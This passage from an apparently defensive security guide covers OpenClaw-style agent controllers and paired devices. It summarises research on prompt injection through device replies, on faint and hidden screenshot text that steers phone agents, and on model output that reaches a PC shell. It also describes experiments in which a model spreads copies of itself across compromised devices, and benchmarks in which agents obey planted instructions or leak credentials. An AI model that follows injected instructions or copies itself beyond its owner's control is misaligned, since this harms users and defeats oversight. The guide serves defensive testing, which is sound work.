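2. Disconnect the devices from their own side, by closing the app or stopping the node host. Stryker told employees not to connect to its network from any device, according to a source quoted in Insurance Journal's *Stryker Remains Offline After Cyberattack Linked to Iran Group* (2026).
3. Copy the disk and logs to storage the attacker cannot change. OpenClaw keeps its logs under `/tmp` by default, and many systems empty that folder when they restart.
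4. From a clean machine, revoke the controller's keys at the model provider, chat services and any other outside account.
5. Work out which starting point the attacker had and list everything within reach of it.
6. Check the devices, and reinstall any computer on which the attacker could have run shell commands. After the Kaseya attack, CISA (2021) recommended a detection tool that could examine both the management servers and the machines they managed.
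7. Rebuild the controller from a fresh copy of the software and enter its settings again.
8. Pair the devices again with new keys, approve their commands, and reopen the chat channels last.

If the evidence points only to a stolen credential with limited access, the owner can probably skip the rebuilding but should still revoke the credential, remove unfamiliar devices and review the settings.

At the start of an incident, it is better to disconnect too much than too little. Kaseya took its hosted servers offline on the first day, although it had no evidence that attackers had reached customers there, and began restoring service nine days later. Early conclusions can also be wrong. Stryker at first reported no sign of malware, but its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on 23 March, disclosed that the attacker had used a malicious file to run commands and hide activity, though the file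 could not spread.

Much of what the controller stored is no longer reliable after an attacker has controlled its host:

| Item | Why the owner cannot trust it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | The attacker, or even a steered model in some versions, could have saved unsafe changes | Start from the defaults |
| Logs and saved conversations | The attacker could have edited them | Compare them with records held by outside services |
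| A security audit run on the old host | The attacker could have replaced the program that runs it | Run it again after rebuilding |
| Pairing records and shell approvals | They may include the attacker's devices and commands | Delete them and approve everything again |
| Skills, memory and context files | Planted instructions could steer the new agent | Read them before restoring any |
| Backups | Recent ones may contain the attacker's changes | Use one from before the attack and replace its credentials |

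According to OpenClaw, restoring a cell made with `openclaw fleet` automatically replaces the Gateway's token, but the owner has to replace the other secrets in the backup separately.

Suppose the developer has split the fleet between a home controller and a build controller, and an attacker takes over only the home controller. The build controller can keep running once the developer has checked that the two shared no credentials and that nobody has tampered with the code repository. If a single controller had run everything, the attacker could have copied the signing key. The developer would then have to replace the key and get users' computers to stop accepting the old one, because until then those computers would accept updates the attacker signed with it.

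## Protecting the controller from a compromised device

Splitting a fleet still leaves each controller exposed to its own devices, because a paired device also sends data back. A phone responds to commands with calendar entries, photos, screenshots and file names, and it sends unrequested events, such as new notifications. An attacker who controls the phone can choose the contents of all of these.

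Suppose an attacker takes over one device in the running example, with a single controller for all three. The developer has already removed the operator credential from the phone, so the attacker cannot simply log in and direct the agent. To get beyond the device's own data, the attacker can plant instructions in its replies and try to steer the model, or exploit a flaw in the code that handles those replies and run a program on the controller. The attacker could then reach this many of the ten kinds of data:

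| Compromised device | Its own data | If its replies steer the model | If its replies let the attacker run code on the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Laptop | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Build server | 2 | 8 | 9 |

For the laptop and build server, the earlier counts included only each device's own data because they left out attacks that steer the agent through a device's replies. Removing the phone's credential does not lower the phone's highest count, but an attacker can now reach that count only if the model or the controller's code fails.

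Researchers showed in July 2026 that a malicious app on an Android phone could run commands on the computer controlling the phone. The app could do this even though it has less power than someone who controls the whole phone, since Android normally keeps it out of other apps' private data.

### Controlling a phone through its screen

Some agents operate a phone much as a person does. A program on a PC takes a screenshot of the phone and sends it to a model that accepts images. The model picks an action, such as tapping a button or typing text. The program performs the action, takes another screenshot and repeats the process. The agent can therefore use almost any app, even if the app's developer never planned for agents to use it.

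Assistants that come with a phone, such as Samsung's Bixby, get their access to the phone from the manufacturer. Independent agents often use the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool that developers use to test a phone from a computer. It lets the computer copy files, simulate taps and run commands on the phone. The owner must turn on USB or wireless debugging and leave it on for the agent to keep working.

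Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, tested five open-source agents of this kind: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. The attacker had one malicious app on the phone, which could run in the background but could not alter Android, the agent or the model. The researchers ran each attack 20 times against each agent, using two unmodified phones and a Windows laptop.

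| What the malicious app does | Permission it needs | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| Draws very faint text over the screen | Drawing over other apps | All five |
| Puts text under the display's rounded corners or camera cut-out | Drawing over other apps | All five |
| Shows a fake login screen over a real app | Accessibility service | All five |
| Changes a screenshot before the PC collects it | Shared storage | All except MobA |
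| Listens to text on its way to the phone's keyboard app | None | Open-AutoGLM, Mobile-Agent-v3, MobA |
| Reads typed text through the accessibility service | Accessibility service | All five |
| Gets a command to run on the PC | Depends on how the text reaches the model | All except Open-AutoGLM |

Every agent fell to at least six of the seven attacks, and Mobile-Agent-v3 fell to all of them.

The hidden-text attacks work because a screenshot can contain text that a person cannot see. Zhang and colleagues tested six models on text at 2% opacity, which they put below the usual threshold of human vision, and every model read it in at least 18 of 20 trials. A screenshot is also a full rectangle, even on a phone with rounded corners. On a Pixel 4, one corner hides a strip nearly 80 pixels wide, enough for a short instruction.

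These trials measured only whether a model could read the faint text, which was a harmless sentence. Zhang and colleagues deliberately did not write persuasive instructions. A score of 20 out of 20 therefore means that the attacker can reliably deliver a prompt injection, but the model may still ignore it.

The user had asked the agent to log in to the messaging app WeChat. When WeChat opened, the malicious app covered it with a fake login screen, and in all 100 trials the agent tried to enter the credentials there. This attack needs no hidden instruction because the agent is following a correct plan based on false information, as with the altered email address in the meeting notes.

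Two of the attacks only collect information, but they can still expose accounts beyond the phone because an agent may type passwords that its owner gave it on the PC. Open-AutoGLM sends all its text to the keyboard app in a broadcast, a message that any app can register to receive. MobA and Mobile-Agent-v3 use broadcasts only for characters that the ordinary method cannot handle, but The Hacker News, a security news site, found that a single accented letter or emoji makes MobA broadcast the whole message.

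### From a screenshot to a command on the PC

An app gets from the phone to the PC by exploiting two mistakes in how the agents handle data.

A malicious app can mislead an agent that keeps its screenshots where other apps can change them. Four of the agents saved each screenshot in the phone's shared storage, under a name an attacker could predict, and fetched it with a separate command. The gap between saving and fetching lasted from 50 to 500 milliseconds, about 210 on average. In that time, an app with access to shared storage could alter the image, and the model read the added content in 19 or 20 of 20 trials. OpenClaw's file bridge had a similar gap between checking a file and using it. MobA avoids the problem by streaming the image straight to the PC, which leaves no file on the phone to change.

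The other mistake is on the PC, where four of the agents inserted the text the model chose to type into a command line and passed it to the shell. A shell treats certain characters as the end of one command and the start of another, so text meant for a message box on the phone could run as a command on the PC. Planted text opened the Windows calculator in all 20 trials against each of AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3 and MobA.

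Zhang and colleagues combined the two in an attack on AppAgent, the only agent on which they demonstrated the whole chain. The user asked it to send a WeChat message. Faint text on the screen claimed that the network was busy and asked the agent to wait three seconds, which gave the malicious app more time to alter the next screenshot. The altered image contained an instruction to type different text, part of which then ran on the PC and wrote a harmless file.

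This version needed permission to draw over other apps as well as access to shared storage. Zhang and colleagues also claim that storage access alone is enough, which is plausible because tampering almost always worked without the longer wait.

An attacker who can run commands on the PC can use the owner's files, any stored passwords and the PC's connections to other phones. But the attack only works if the malicious app is already on the phone, debugging is switched on and the agent is in the middle of a task. Zhang told The Hacker News that his team had no evidence of anyone using these techniques outside the laboratory.

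One variant might not need a malicious app. The researchers hid content in an image's colours while leaving its brightness unchanged, and the models could read it. An attacker could send such an image through a messaging app and wait for the agent to screenshot it. The researchers suggest this extension but did not measure how often it would work.

The Hacker News checked the agents' public code on 17 July 2026 and found that the flaws remained. AppAgent now removed spaces and single quotes from the text, but left other characters with special meaning to the shell. Zhang said the maintainers had not replied to his team's private reports. None of the five projects had published a security policy, so there was no clear place to send a report.

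Microsoft made the same mistake with shells in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents. According to The Hacker News, model output that reached a shell led to two CVEs, which Microsoft fixed.

OpenClaw's Android app controls the screen through the accessibility service instead of the debugging bridge, so these results do not directly apply to it. A fake login screen might still mislead its model.

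### Checking what a device sends

A controller can apply its defences in the order in which a message passes through it.

The controller should first identify which device sent a message from the authenticated connection rather than from a name inside the message. OpenClaw applies this rule to presence events, which record when a device was last active. The Gateway accepts them only over a device's authenticated connection, and updates the record only if that device is already paired. Without these checks, an attacker with a compromised laptop could make a stolen phone appear to be active at home.

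A compromised phone still has its valid key, so it can send false data that passes authentication. Authentication does let the operator revoke the right device and the controller limit each device to its own records. OpenClaw needed a separate fix to enforce that limit after one device could act on another's pairing request.

Next, the controller should check the message against a fixed format for that command. A request for free disk space should return one number. A calendar search could return a list of events, each with a start, an end and a title of limited length, and the controller would reject anything else. An attacker can still put an instruction in a title, but the length limit leaves less room for it.

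A file name can include a path to another folder, so when a phone sends a photo, the controller should save it under a name it generates itself. It should also open images in a sandbox, since a deliberately malformed image can exploit a flaw in the program that reads it.

Screenshots should go directly to the controller, as MobA's do, or stay in storage that only the agent's app can open. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the agent take several screenshots in quick succession and compare them, but an app that altered all of them in the same way would probably go undetected.

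A private channel protects an image only after the phone has captured it, so it does not remove faint text that was already on the screen. Raising the contrast before the model sees the image may help, though Zhang and colleagues call this partial protection. They know of no straightforward software solution for text in the corners, but blanking out those areas is a workaround.

The agent can detect many fake login screens by querying Android for the foreground app before and after each action and checking that app against a list of those the task needs. A fake WeChat login screen, for example, would belong to an app other than WeChat.

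Stopping an accessibility service from reading typed text is harder. Zhang and colleagues list a remedy for this attack, but it concerns shared memory and temporary files and would not prevent the attack. Owners can check which apps have accessibility access and avoid giving the agent passwords.

If an attacker controls the whole phone, the checks that run there no longer help, and only the controller's own checks still work. The phone can send a false screenshot through a private channel and misreport which app is in front.

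The most reliable of those defenses is to keep model output away from the shell. The controller starts the program directly and passes each argument separately, so the PC's shell never interprets the text. Zhang and colleagues call attacks on the PC's shell entirely preventable. On Android, the usual ADB command starts another shell on the phone, so the controller must also prevent that shell from interpreting the text as commands.

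Open-AutoGLM protects the PC by passing arguments separately and encoding the text. But it sends the encoded text in a broadcast that other apps can receive, and anyone can reverse the encoding. A better design would restrict the broadcast to apps signed with the same developer's key, or address it to one particular app.

Finally, the controller should label everything a device returns as untrusted before a model reads it, including text that looks like a system notice. Designs that separate a planner from a reader can then apply the same rules to a phone's replies as to a stranger's email. In the running example, this would limit a compromised phone to its own five kinds of data, provided the labels and the code that handles replies both worked.

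### Events that start a run

An event is riskier than a reply in one respect, because the attacker can choose when to send it. If the developer has set the agent to act on the phone's notifications, a compromised phone can send a fake one to start a run when nobody is watching.

In version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw restricted summaries and other events that originate on a device to the limits meant for that device, so they cannot lead to wider use of tools on the Gateway's machine. OpenClaw warns that automations relying on the wider access may need changes. For example, a notification might no longer trigger a script on the home server.

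The documentation describes this as protection for tools on the host. An operator who uses notifications to start tasks should also check whether those tasks can send commands to other paired devices. A task started by a parcel notification may need to add a calendar entry, but it doesn't need to run a shell command on the build server.

A confirmation prompt can help if a fixed rule triggers it. Open-AutoGLM prompts the user to confirm sensitive actions, but the model decides which actions are sensitive from a screenshot the attacker may have altered. A rule that every payment needs approval does not depend on the screenshot. The approval should also come from a different device, since an attacker who controls the phone could tap "allow" there.

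### Models that copy themselves between devices

An attacker who controls one device may also spread to others without going through the controller. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied whether a worm (malware that spreads between machines on its own) could carry an AI model and run it on the devices it took over. Both work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

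A conventional worm can use only the methods its author gave it, while a model might work out how to use an unfamiliar device. A model with copies on thousands of devices would also have no central server to shut down. Zhou and Freeman conclude that small models may be months away from spreading like this on cheap consumer devices, though the number of copies would take days to double.

Their evidence comes from separate experiments, each with part of the problem removed:

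| Experiment | Result | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model on cheap hardware | Fifteen Android TV boxes together ran a model with about 25 billion parameters | The researchers had connected the boxes themselves |
| Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware | A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine types | Finding and breaking into the device |
| Spreading through a network | GLM-5.2, a very large model, reached all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials, and seven in the other | Getting past any login, and running GLM-5.2 on the devices |

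The TV boxes cost about $55 each and together produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. At that speed, they would take more than eight minutes to write a 200-token command.

The network experiment is the closest to a real worm, but GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, which is far too large for the simulated devices. It ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. Tom's Hardware reports that no other openly available model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The experiment shows that a large model can organise the spread of a smaller one, but does not show that the smaller model can continue alone.

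The researchers also made the break-in easy by giving every simulated device a debugging port that accepted connections without a login. *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report from volny.centrum.cz, points out that standard Android keeps the debugging bridge off until the owner enables it, and asks the owner to approve a new computer. However, some cheap TV boxes leave the factory with the port open. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices (a botnet), infected more than two million devices, mostly boxes of this general type, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*.

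The Czech report also gives Anthropic's estimate that a botnet that size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, but that their combined computing power would be no more than that of roughly 40 high-end data-centre processors.

When earlier copies of the 9-billion-parameter model passed notes to later ones, the later copies' success rate at setting themselves up rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. A worm that learned to use one device in a fleet of similar ones could probably use the rest more easily.

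Extrapolating from small models' past rate of improvement, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's performance on this test by the end of 2026. The test is simplified, and a model that passed it would still need a way into devices that require a login.

Better hardware makes self-copying easier. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026) describes a different experiment, in which a model with 27 billion parameters spread across four computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt. It needed only one high-end graphics processor at a time and produced working copies in 33% of attempts. In a mixed fleet, a model is therefore more likely to copy itself to a workstation with a good graphics card than to a phone.

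A worm that took over a controller could also reach its devices without breaking into them. If the controller can run shell commands on its devices without approval, the worm would have much the same access that GLM-5.2 had through the open debugging port, and it would not have to search for targets. Limiting the controller to the narrow commands described earlier would remove that access.

Operators can reduce the risk from such worms now by switching off debugging on any device that does not need it. Where an agent needs debugging access, they can connect the device by USB cable instead of wirelessly. Cheap TV boxes and similar appliances belong on a separate network from the controller. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that owners often cannot patch such devices and have to replace them.

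A model is also hard to copy unnoticed. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* lists transfers of several gigabytes and unusual traffic between machines among the signs of spread. Limiting the size of device replies would stop a worm from sending a model through the controller's ordinary messages. But the worm could download the model from a public site instead, so the operator would also have to restrict which internet addresses each computer can contact.

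## Testing whether the separation holds

After splitting the fleet, narrowing the commands and restricting the accounts, an operator still has to test whether those limits work on the real machines. Someone may have mistyped a setting, or an update may have changed a default, as one did with OpenClaw's session tools.

### Claims that one attack can disprove

Suppose the developer in the running example has moved the build server, with its three narrow commands, to a second controller, and has removed the operator credential from the phone. The home controller still commands the phone and the laptop. "The build server is isolated" is too vague to test. "Someone who controls the home server cannot get the signing key" is better, because a single successful attack would disprove it. The assessor, who may be the developer or an outsider, writes at least one such claim for each of the five starting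 points:

| Starting point | Claim | What should stop the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Home agent's model steered by injected text | Cannot read the phone's text messages | Home Gateway's command policy |
| Stolen credential with the read scope | Cannot fetch new data from any device | Home Gateway's check on scopes |
| Stolen administrator credential | Cannot read the phone's location | Location setting in the phone's app |
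| Full control of the home controller's host | Cannot get the signing key | No connection or login to the build server |
| Control of the phone | Cannot use the phone's credential to command the laptop | Home Gateway's check on scopes |

A claim about data should cover every route to that data. If the laptop keeps a synchronised copy of the phone's text messages, a steered model could read them there with a shell command. A claim that the model cannot read the text messages would then be false, even though the Gateway's policy worked.

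For each claim, the assessor can follow the same procedure:

1. Set up test copies of the controllers and devices, with the same software versions and settings but invented data.
2. Plant a different canary in each kind of data on each device.
3. Remove the limit that should stop the attack, make the request, and confirm that the canary arrives. Without this step, a phone that was merely asleep would look like a successful defence.
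4. Restore the limit and try again from the starting point.
5. Search for the canary everywhere the data could have gone.
6. Record the software versions, the exact text or command, any canaries found, and what stopped the attack.
7. Reset the machines so that one test does not affect the next.

If one gate refuses a command, the gates after it remain untested. To test the location setting in the phone's app, the assessor needs a program that acts as a hostile Gateway and sends the command directly to the phone. The same program should send commands that the phone never declared, to find out whether the app rejects them.

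An attack can also end before it reaches the gates if the model ignores the planted text. The assessor should therefore run each injection test both with the real model and with a short script that always makes the forbidden call, much as Fokou did with Parallax. The real model's results show how often it can be steered, and the script's results show whether the gates block the forbidden call when it is.

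### Planting and finding canaries

In the example, the developer could add a contact with an invented surname to the phone, a nonsense word to a document on the laptop, and a fake signing key to the build server. Each marker has to be unique so that it identifies the device and the kind of data it came from. Niu and colleagues end each marker with six random letters and digits, which gives about 2.2 billion possible endings and makes a match by chance very unlikely.

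The search should include places people do not think of as outputs, such as logs. Niu and colleagues found that OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw all mask known credentials on the screen but write them in full to the Gateway's log. In the example, a thief with the read scope cannot fetch a contact from the phone but may find a copy in the log of an old conversation. The developer needs a separate claim about these copies.

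An exact search misses a canary that a model has translated, shortened or encoded, so the assessor can also search for common encodings and plant a fake login that raises an alert when anyone tries to use it. The assessor should list the permitted data flows as well. An agent normally sends whatever it reads to the model provider, so a canary found there is a failure only if the operator meant to keep that data from the provider.

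### Checking every way to issue a credential

A program can test every case of OpenClaw's rule that a new credential may contain only scopes that both the approver and the device already have. The five scopes (read, write, approvals, pairing and administrator) form 32 possible sets, including the empty set. The program tries all 32,768 combinations of the approver's scopes, the device's approved scopes and the requested scopes, and compares the Gateway's answers with those from a few lines of separate code. New devices need their own tests, because the approver's scopes are the only limit on a first approval.

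The program should repeat the requests through every route that can issue or widen a credential, including the app, the chat command, token rotation, setup codes and re-pairing. Several of OpenClaw's flaws in 2026 each affected only one route, so testing the others would have missed them. The program should also try requests that leave out the list of scopes, ask for roles the device never had, or concern somebody else's device.

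Another test checks for privilege increases that take several steps. A program starts with one limited credential, performs every operation it allows, and repeats the process with any new credentials it obtains until no more appear. The test fails if any of these credentials has a scope that the original lacked. The program should run on a different machine from the Gateway, because OpenClaw silently approves local programs by design, which would make the test fail.

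These checks are cheap enough to run after every update, and OpenClaw's repeated flaws in this area are a good reason to do so.

### SafeClawArena

Public benchmarks are a source of attacks to try, but they cannot show that a particular fleet is safe. In June 2026, Niu and colleagues released SafeClawArena, which runs each of its 406 tasks in a new container with the real agent software. Only the Google services are simulated, so no stolen data leaves the container. The agent's working folder holds fake passwords and keys containing canaries.

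An ordinary program, not a language model, then searches nine places: the agent's reply, its outgoing messages, its calls to the simulated Google services, its memory, the Gateway's log, the settings, the working files, data sent to other web services, and the output of scheduled jobs. Canaries cannot detect every kind of attack, so some tasks use other checks:

| Kind of attack | Tasks | Example | What the program checks |
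|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and plugins | 100 | A skill's helper script collects passwords when it starts | Whether the skill or plugin achieved its hidden aim |
| Saved memory and settings | 60 | An email leads the agent to save a "preference" for showing secrets | Whether the change survives a restart and affects later behaviour |
| Data crossing a boundary | 146 | The agent emails a settings file that contains live passwords | Whether a canary appears where it should not |
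| Instructions in documents | 100 | A status report tells the agent to undo a healthy software release | Whether the agent follows the document or the user |

The researchers tested three platforms with five models. The percentages are the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
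| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |

All 20 malicious plugins succeeded on both OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model was used. A more cautious model did not always help against harmful scripts bundled with legitimate-looking skills either. When the user asked the agent to run such a script on NemoClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 ran it in eight of 20 tasks where GPT-5.4 declined.

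SeClaw, the hardened version of OpenClaw, reduced attacks on GPT-5.4 by more than two thirds but barely changed the total for Claude Opus 4.6. The totals conceal a good deal:

| Kind of attack | GPT-5.4: OpenClaw → SeClaw | Claude Opus 4.6: OpenClaw → SeClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and plugins | 77% → 24% | 54% → 18% |
| Saved memory and settings | 76.7% → 30% | 10% → 31.7% |
| Data crossing a boundary | 67.8% → 14.4% | 8.2% → 17.1% |
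| Instructions in documents | 61% → 26% | 17% → 23% |

Niu and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 had been leaking credentials in free-form messages, which SeClaw replaces with structured tool calls. They say results for Claude Opus 4.6 changed little because it already resisted most attacks on OpenClaw, but that is only part of the explanation. With Claude, SeClaw prevented 36 successful attacks through skills and plugins, 20 of them by not loading the plugins at all. But successful attacks in the other three groups rose from 35 to 67, which nearly cancelled the gain.

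A structured tool call can itself cause a leak. Gemini 3.1 Pro had left credentials out of its messages on OpenClaw, but SeClaw's tool had a required field, which the model filled with the real credential. Something similar may have happened with Claude, though the researchers do not show that it did.

SeClaw also lacks the features that 26 of the attacks need. On the other 380 tasks, the attack success rate for GPT-5.4 still fell from at least 68% to 23%. For Claude, it rose from at most 18% to 22%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

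But Claude's security score on the benchmark, which runs from 0 to 1, improved from 0.69 to 0.85. The benchmark deducts points for each leaked credential based on how serious the leak is, and apparently counts partial leaks that don't qualify as successful attacks. If an assessor reported only one of these measures, their conclusion about SeClaw could depend on which one they chose.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to both models, and the OpenClaw version tested dates from March 2026, before many of the fixes to pairing and the sandbox. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to a current installation. The more lasting result is that the same defence can help one model and not another, so the assessor should test the combination of model and defence in use. The assessor should also measure whether a defence works, not just confirm that it is switched on. SeClaw's memory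 checks ran throughout the tests but reduced the attacks they were meant to stop by only about one percentage point.

### Attack stages in six OpenClaw products

In April 2026, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, reported how far six products would go along the usual course of an intrusion. They wrote 205 test cases in 13 categories based on ATT&CK, from first reconnaissance to final damage. The table gives the success rates for five categories and for all 205 cases:

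| Category (cases) | OpenClaw | KimiClaw | ArkClaw | QClaw | AutoClaw | MaxClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (14) | 71% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 93% | 50% |
| Discovery inside the system (29) | 55% | 69% | 76% | 83% | 76% | 48% |
| Access to credentials (14) | 0% | 14% | 21% | 86% | 57% | 7% |
| Lateral movement (12) | 8% | 67% | 8% | 67% | 25% | 0% |
| Sending data out (15) | 0% | 0% | 13% | 80% | 13% | 0% |
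| All cases (205) | 19% | 41% | 30% | 55% | 50% | 16% |

The agents resisted early steps least, partly because those steps look like ordinary maintenance. Listing a computer's network connections helps both an intruder and an owner whose printer has stopped working. An agent that refused every such command would not be very useful, so a high rate in the first two rows does not by itself show that a boundary failed.

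The products also ran on different models, so the table does not show which product is safer. A fairer comparison uses Kimi K2.5 in both OpenClaw and KimiClaw. Lateral movement succeeded in one of 12 cases on OpenClaw and eight of 12 on KimiClaw. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but with so few cases KimiClaw's true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 90%. Wang and colleagues also counted a scan of the local network as successful lateral movement, although a scan finds other machines without entering them.

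They also report results by stage of the agent's operation. For OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini, the success rate was 30% where input enters, 24% in planning, 23% in running tools and 7% where results go back to the user. Each stage is a group of attack categories, and many categories belong to more than one group, so the stages add up to 371 cases although the test had 205. A discovery command, for example, counts towards both running tools and saving state, whether or not the agent saved anything. The figures therefore don't show where an attack got through. An assessor gets better information by recording which gate stopped each attempt.

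### Measuring privilege drift

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, tried to measure how much authority an agent gains during an attack. Their June 2026 study scores the agent's privilege at each step from C, the number of credentials it can use, and A, the number of actions it can take:

privilege = α × C + β × log(A + 1)

The logarithm makes each additional action count for less than the one before. Privilege drift, the total change over a task, averaged 0.03 in ordinary tasks, 0.21 when the researchers injected hostile instructions, and 0.09 when they added defences such as checks before execution. The paper gives no values for the weights α and β, so a reader cannot convert 0.21 into a number of credentials or commands.

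The reported results are also inconsistent. A fall from 0.21 to 0.09 is a reduction of 0.12, but the abstract and two later tables give 0.02. Jamshidi and colleagues ran 800 trials per configuration to measure how often attacks succeeded, but they don't say how many they ran to measure privilege drift. Their margin of error for the 0.21 figure is more consistent with roughly 75 to 200 trials than with 800.

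A more serious problem is that three of the study's compromise rates cannot all describe the same agents under the same conditions. A single agent was compromised in 24% of trials. With seven agents, the rate was 86% if any one of them could trigger an action and 48% if at least four had to agree. If each of the seven had a 24% rate, an average of 1.68 would be compromised per trial. But the group results require an average of at least 2.30, because at least four agents must be compromised in 48% of trials and at least one in another 38%.

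Measuring gained authority is still useful. In a fleet, the assessor can do so more directly by listing the devices, data and scopes available before and after each attack.

None of these three evaluations measures how a compromise spreads from a controller to several paired devices. SafeClawArena comes closest, with ten tasks in which agents share a working folder and one picks up credentials that another left there, but those agents have no paired devices. For now, an assessor has to measure this spread by placing a canary on each device and counting how many canaries are exposed from each starting point.

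### No successes in 60 trials

Suppose the assessor plants 60 different messages and the model obeys none of them. The true success rate could still be near 5%, because an attack with that rate would fail 60 times in a row about once in 20 such tests. After n failures, the highest rate that remains plausible by this standard is

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A low rate can also be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

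chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At a rate of 2%, an attacker with 50 attempts has about a 64% chance. The table combines the two formulas:

| Attempts with no success | Highest plausible rate | Attacker's chance over 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 92% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

For a home assistant that reads dozens of messages from strangers each week, 60 clean trials are therefore weak evidence. Few people will run 3,000 trials by hand, but a program can plant the messages and search for the canaries.

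Both formulas assume that attempts are independent. Sixty repeats of one message mostly show how the model treats that message. If 2% of possible messages always worked and the others never did, repeating a failed message would never succeed, but an attacker who tried 50 different messages would still have a 64% chance of at least one success.

Jamshidi and colleagues use the formula for at least one success to describe attacks that proceed in stages, but that formula suits attacks with separate ways in, any of which is enough. If an attack has three steps that must all succeed, and each has a 50% chance once the previous one has worked, the whole attack has a 12.5% chance of success, not the 87.5% that the formula gives.

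Gates made of ordinary code usually return the same result for the same request, so repeating a request adds little. The assessor should vary the request instead, for example by changing its scope, using unusual file names, or sending two requests at the same moment.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The calculation for 60 trials also assumes that the assessor's messages resemble the attacker's. A real attacker can read OpenClaw's public code to find out what it blocks, then try something else. OpenClaw's shell filter, for example, blocked the full name of a `sort` option but not its abbreviation, so it would have passed any number of tests that used only the full name.

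In their drift study, Jamshidi and colleagues chose the attacks in advance and sorted them by style. The defences lowered the study's risk measure by 0.15 for messages that tried to give the agent a new role, but raised it by 0.01 for hidden instructions. An attacker who tried both would keep using hidden instructions, so the average reduction overstates the protection against such an attacker. SafeClawArena's tasks are also fixed, and because they are public, a developer could tune a defence to pass them.

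To test against an attacker who adapts, the assessor gives a tester the defence's rules, source code and settings. After each failure, the tester learns which gate stopped the attack and revises the attack. A language model can write many of the variations, as in Hu and colleagues' tests of short hints. The operator should set a limit beforehand, perhaps 200 attempts or two days for each claim. If an attack succeeds and the developer fixes the flaw, the tester learns how it was fixed and starts again, because repeating the old attack would show only that the developer had blocked that one.

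Each attempt builds on the last, so the formulas for independent trials do not apply to these results. The assessor should report what the tester knew, how long the tester had and which attempt came closest to working.

This effort is best spent mainly on defences that interpret content, such as filters, classifiers and the model itself. An email can't switch on location in the phone's app, however it is worded, so the tester would have to look for a flaw in the app or another source of the same information, such as the place names in the phone's photos.

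### Laws and guidance an assessor can use

A company may need to show that its tests satisfy an outside party. In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable cybersecurity. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act does not define agents, so the duties that apply to an agent depend on what it does and whom it affects. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that only manages a household's calendar probably is not.

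Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard for Article 15 would have to address the privileges of AI systems that use tools, and that limits on those privileges should be enforced outside the model. Tests that replace the model with a script provide direct evidence of such limits. Nannini and colleagues also consider the provider's basic task to be a complete inventory of an agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The inventory used to work out a controller's reach already covers much of this.

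An assessor cannot yet certify an agent against a finished EU standard. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a confidential working document in early 2026, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

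More specific advice comes from the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agreement on research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) apply least privilege to the current task, so that permissions change as the task does and any increase needs explicit authorisation. They call the principle "not yet an enforceable regulation" but describe it as a baseline requirement in the frameworks they reviewed. Those include work by NIST and guidance from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes advice on software security. An assessor can match each to a test:

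| Source | What it recommends | Test that provides evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | Permissions limited to the current task, with explicit authorisation for more | Request a contact search during a calendar task, and run the credential checks |
| NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Finer levels of trust that depend on how an agent is set up | Repeat the tests for each setup and each level of access |
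| OWASP | Check access before a tool runs, limit the rate of calls, and detect attempts to get around the limits | Send forbidden calls and rapid bursts of calls, then confirm that the gate refused them and raised an alert |

Bengio and colleagues also recommend that the agent's developer build the checks that run before each tool call, and that whoever deploys the agent configure its permissions and avoid giving it excessive access to the host. With a self-hosted controller such as OpenClaw, the operator deploys the agent, so testing the software as shipped does not check the permissions and host access that the operator has set.

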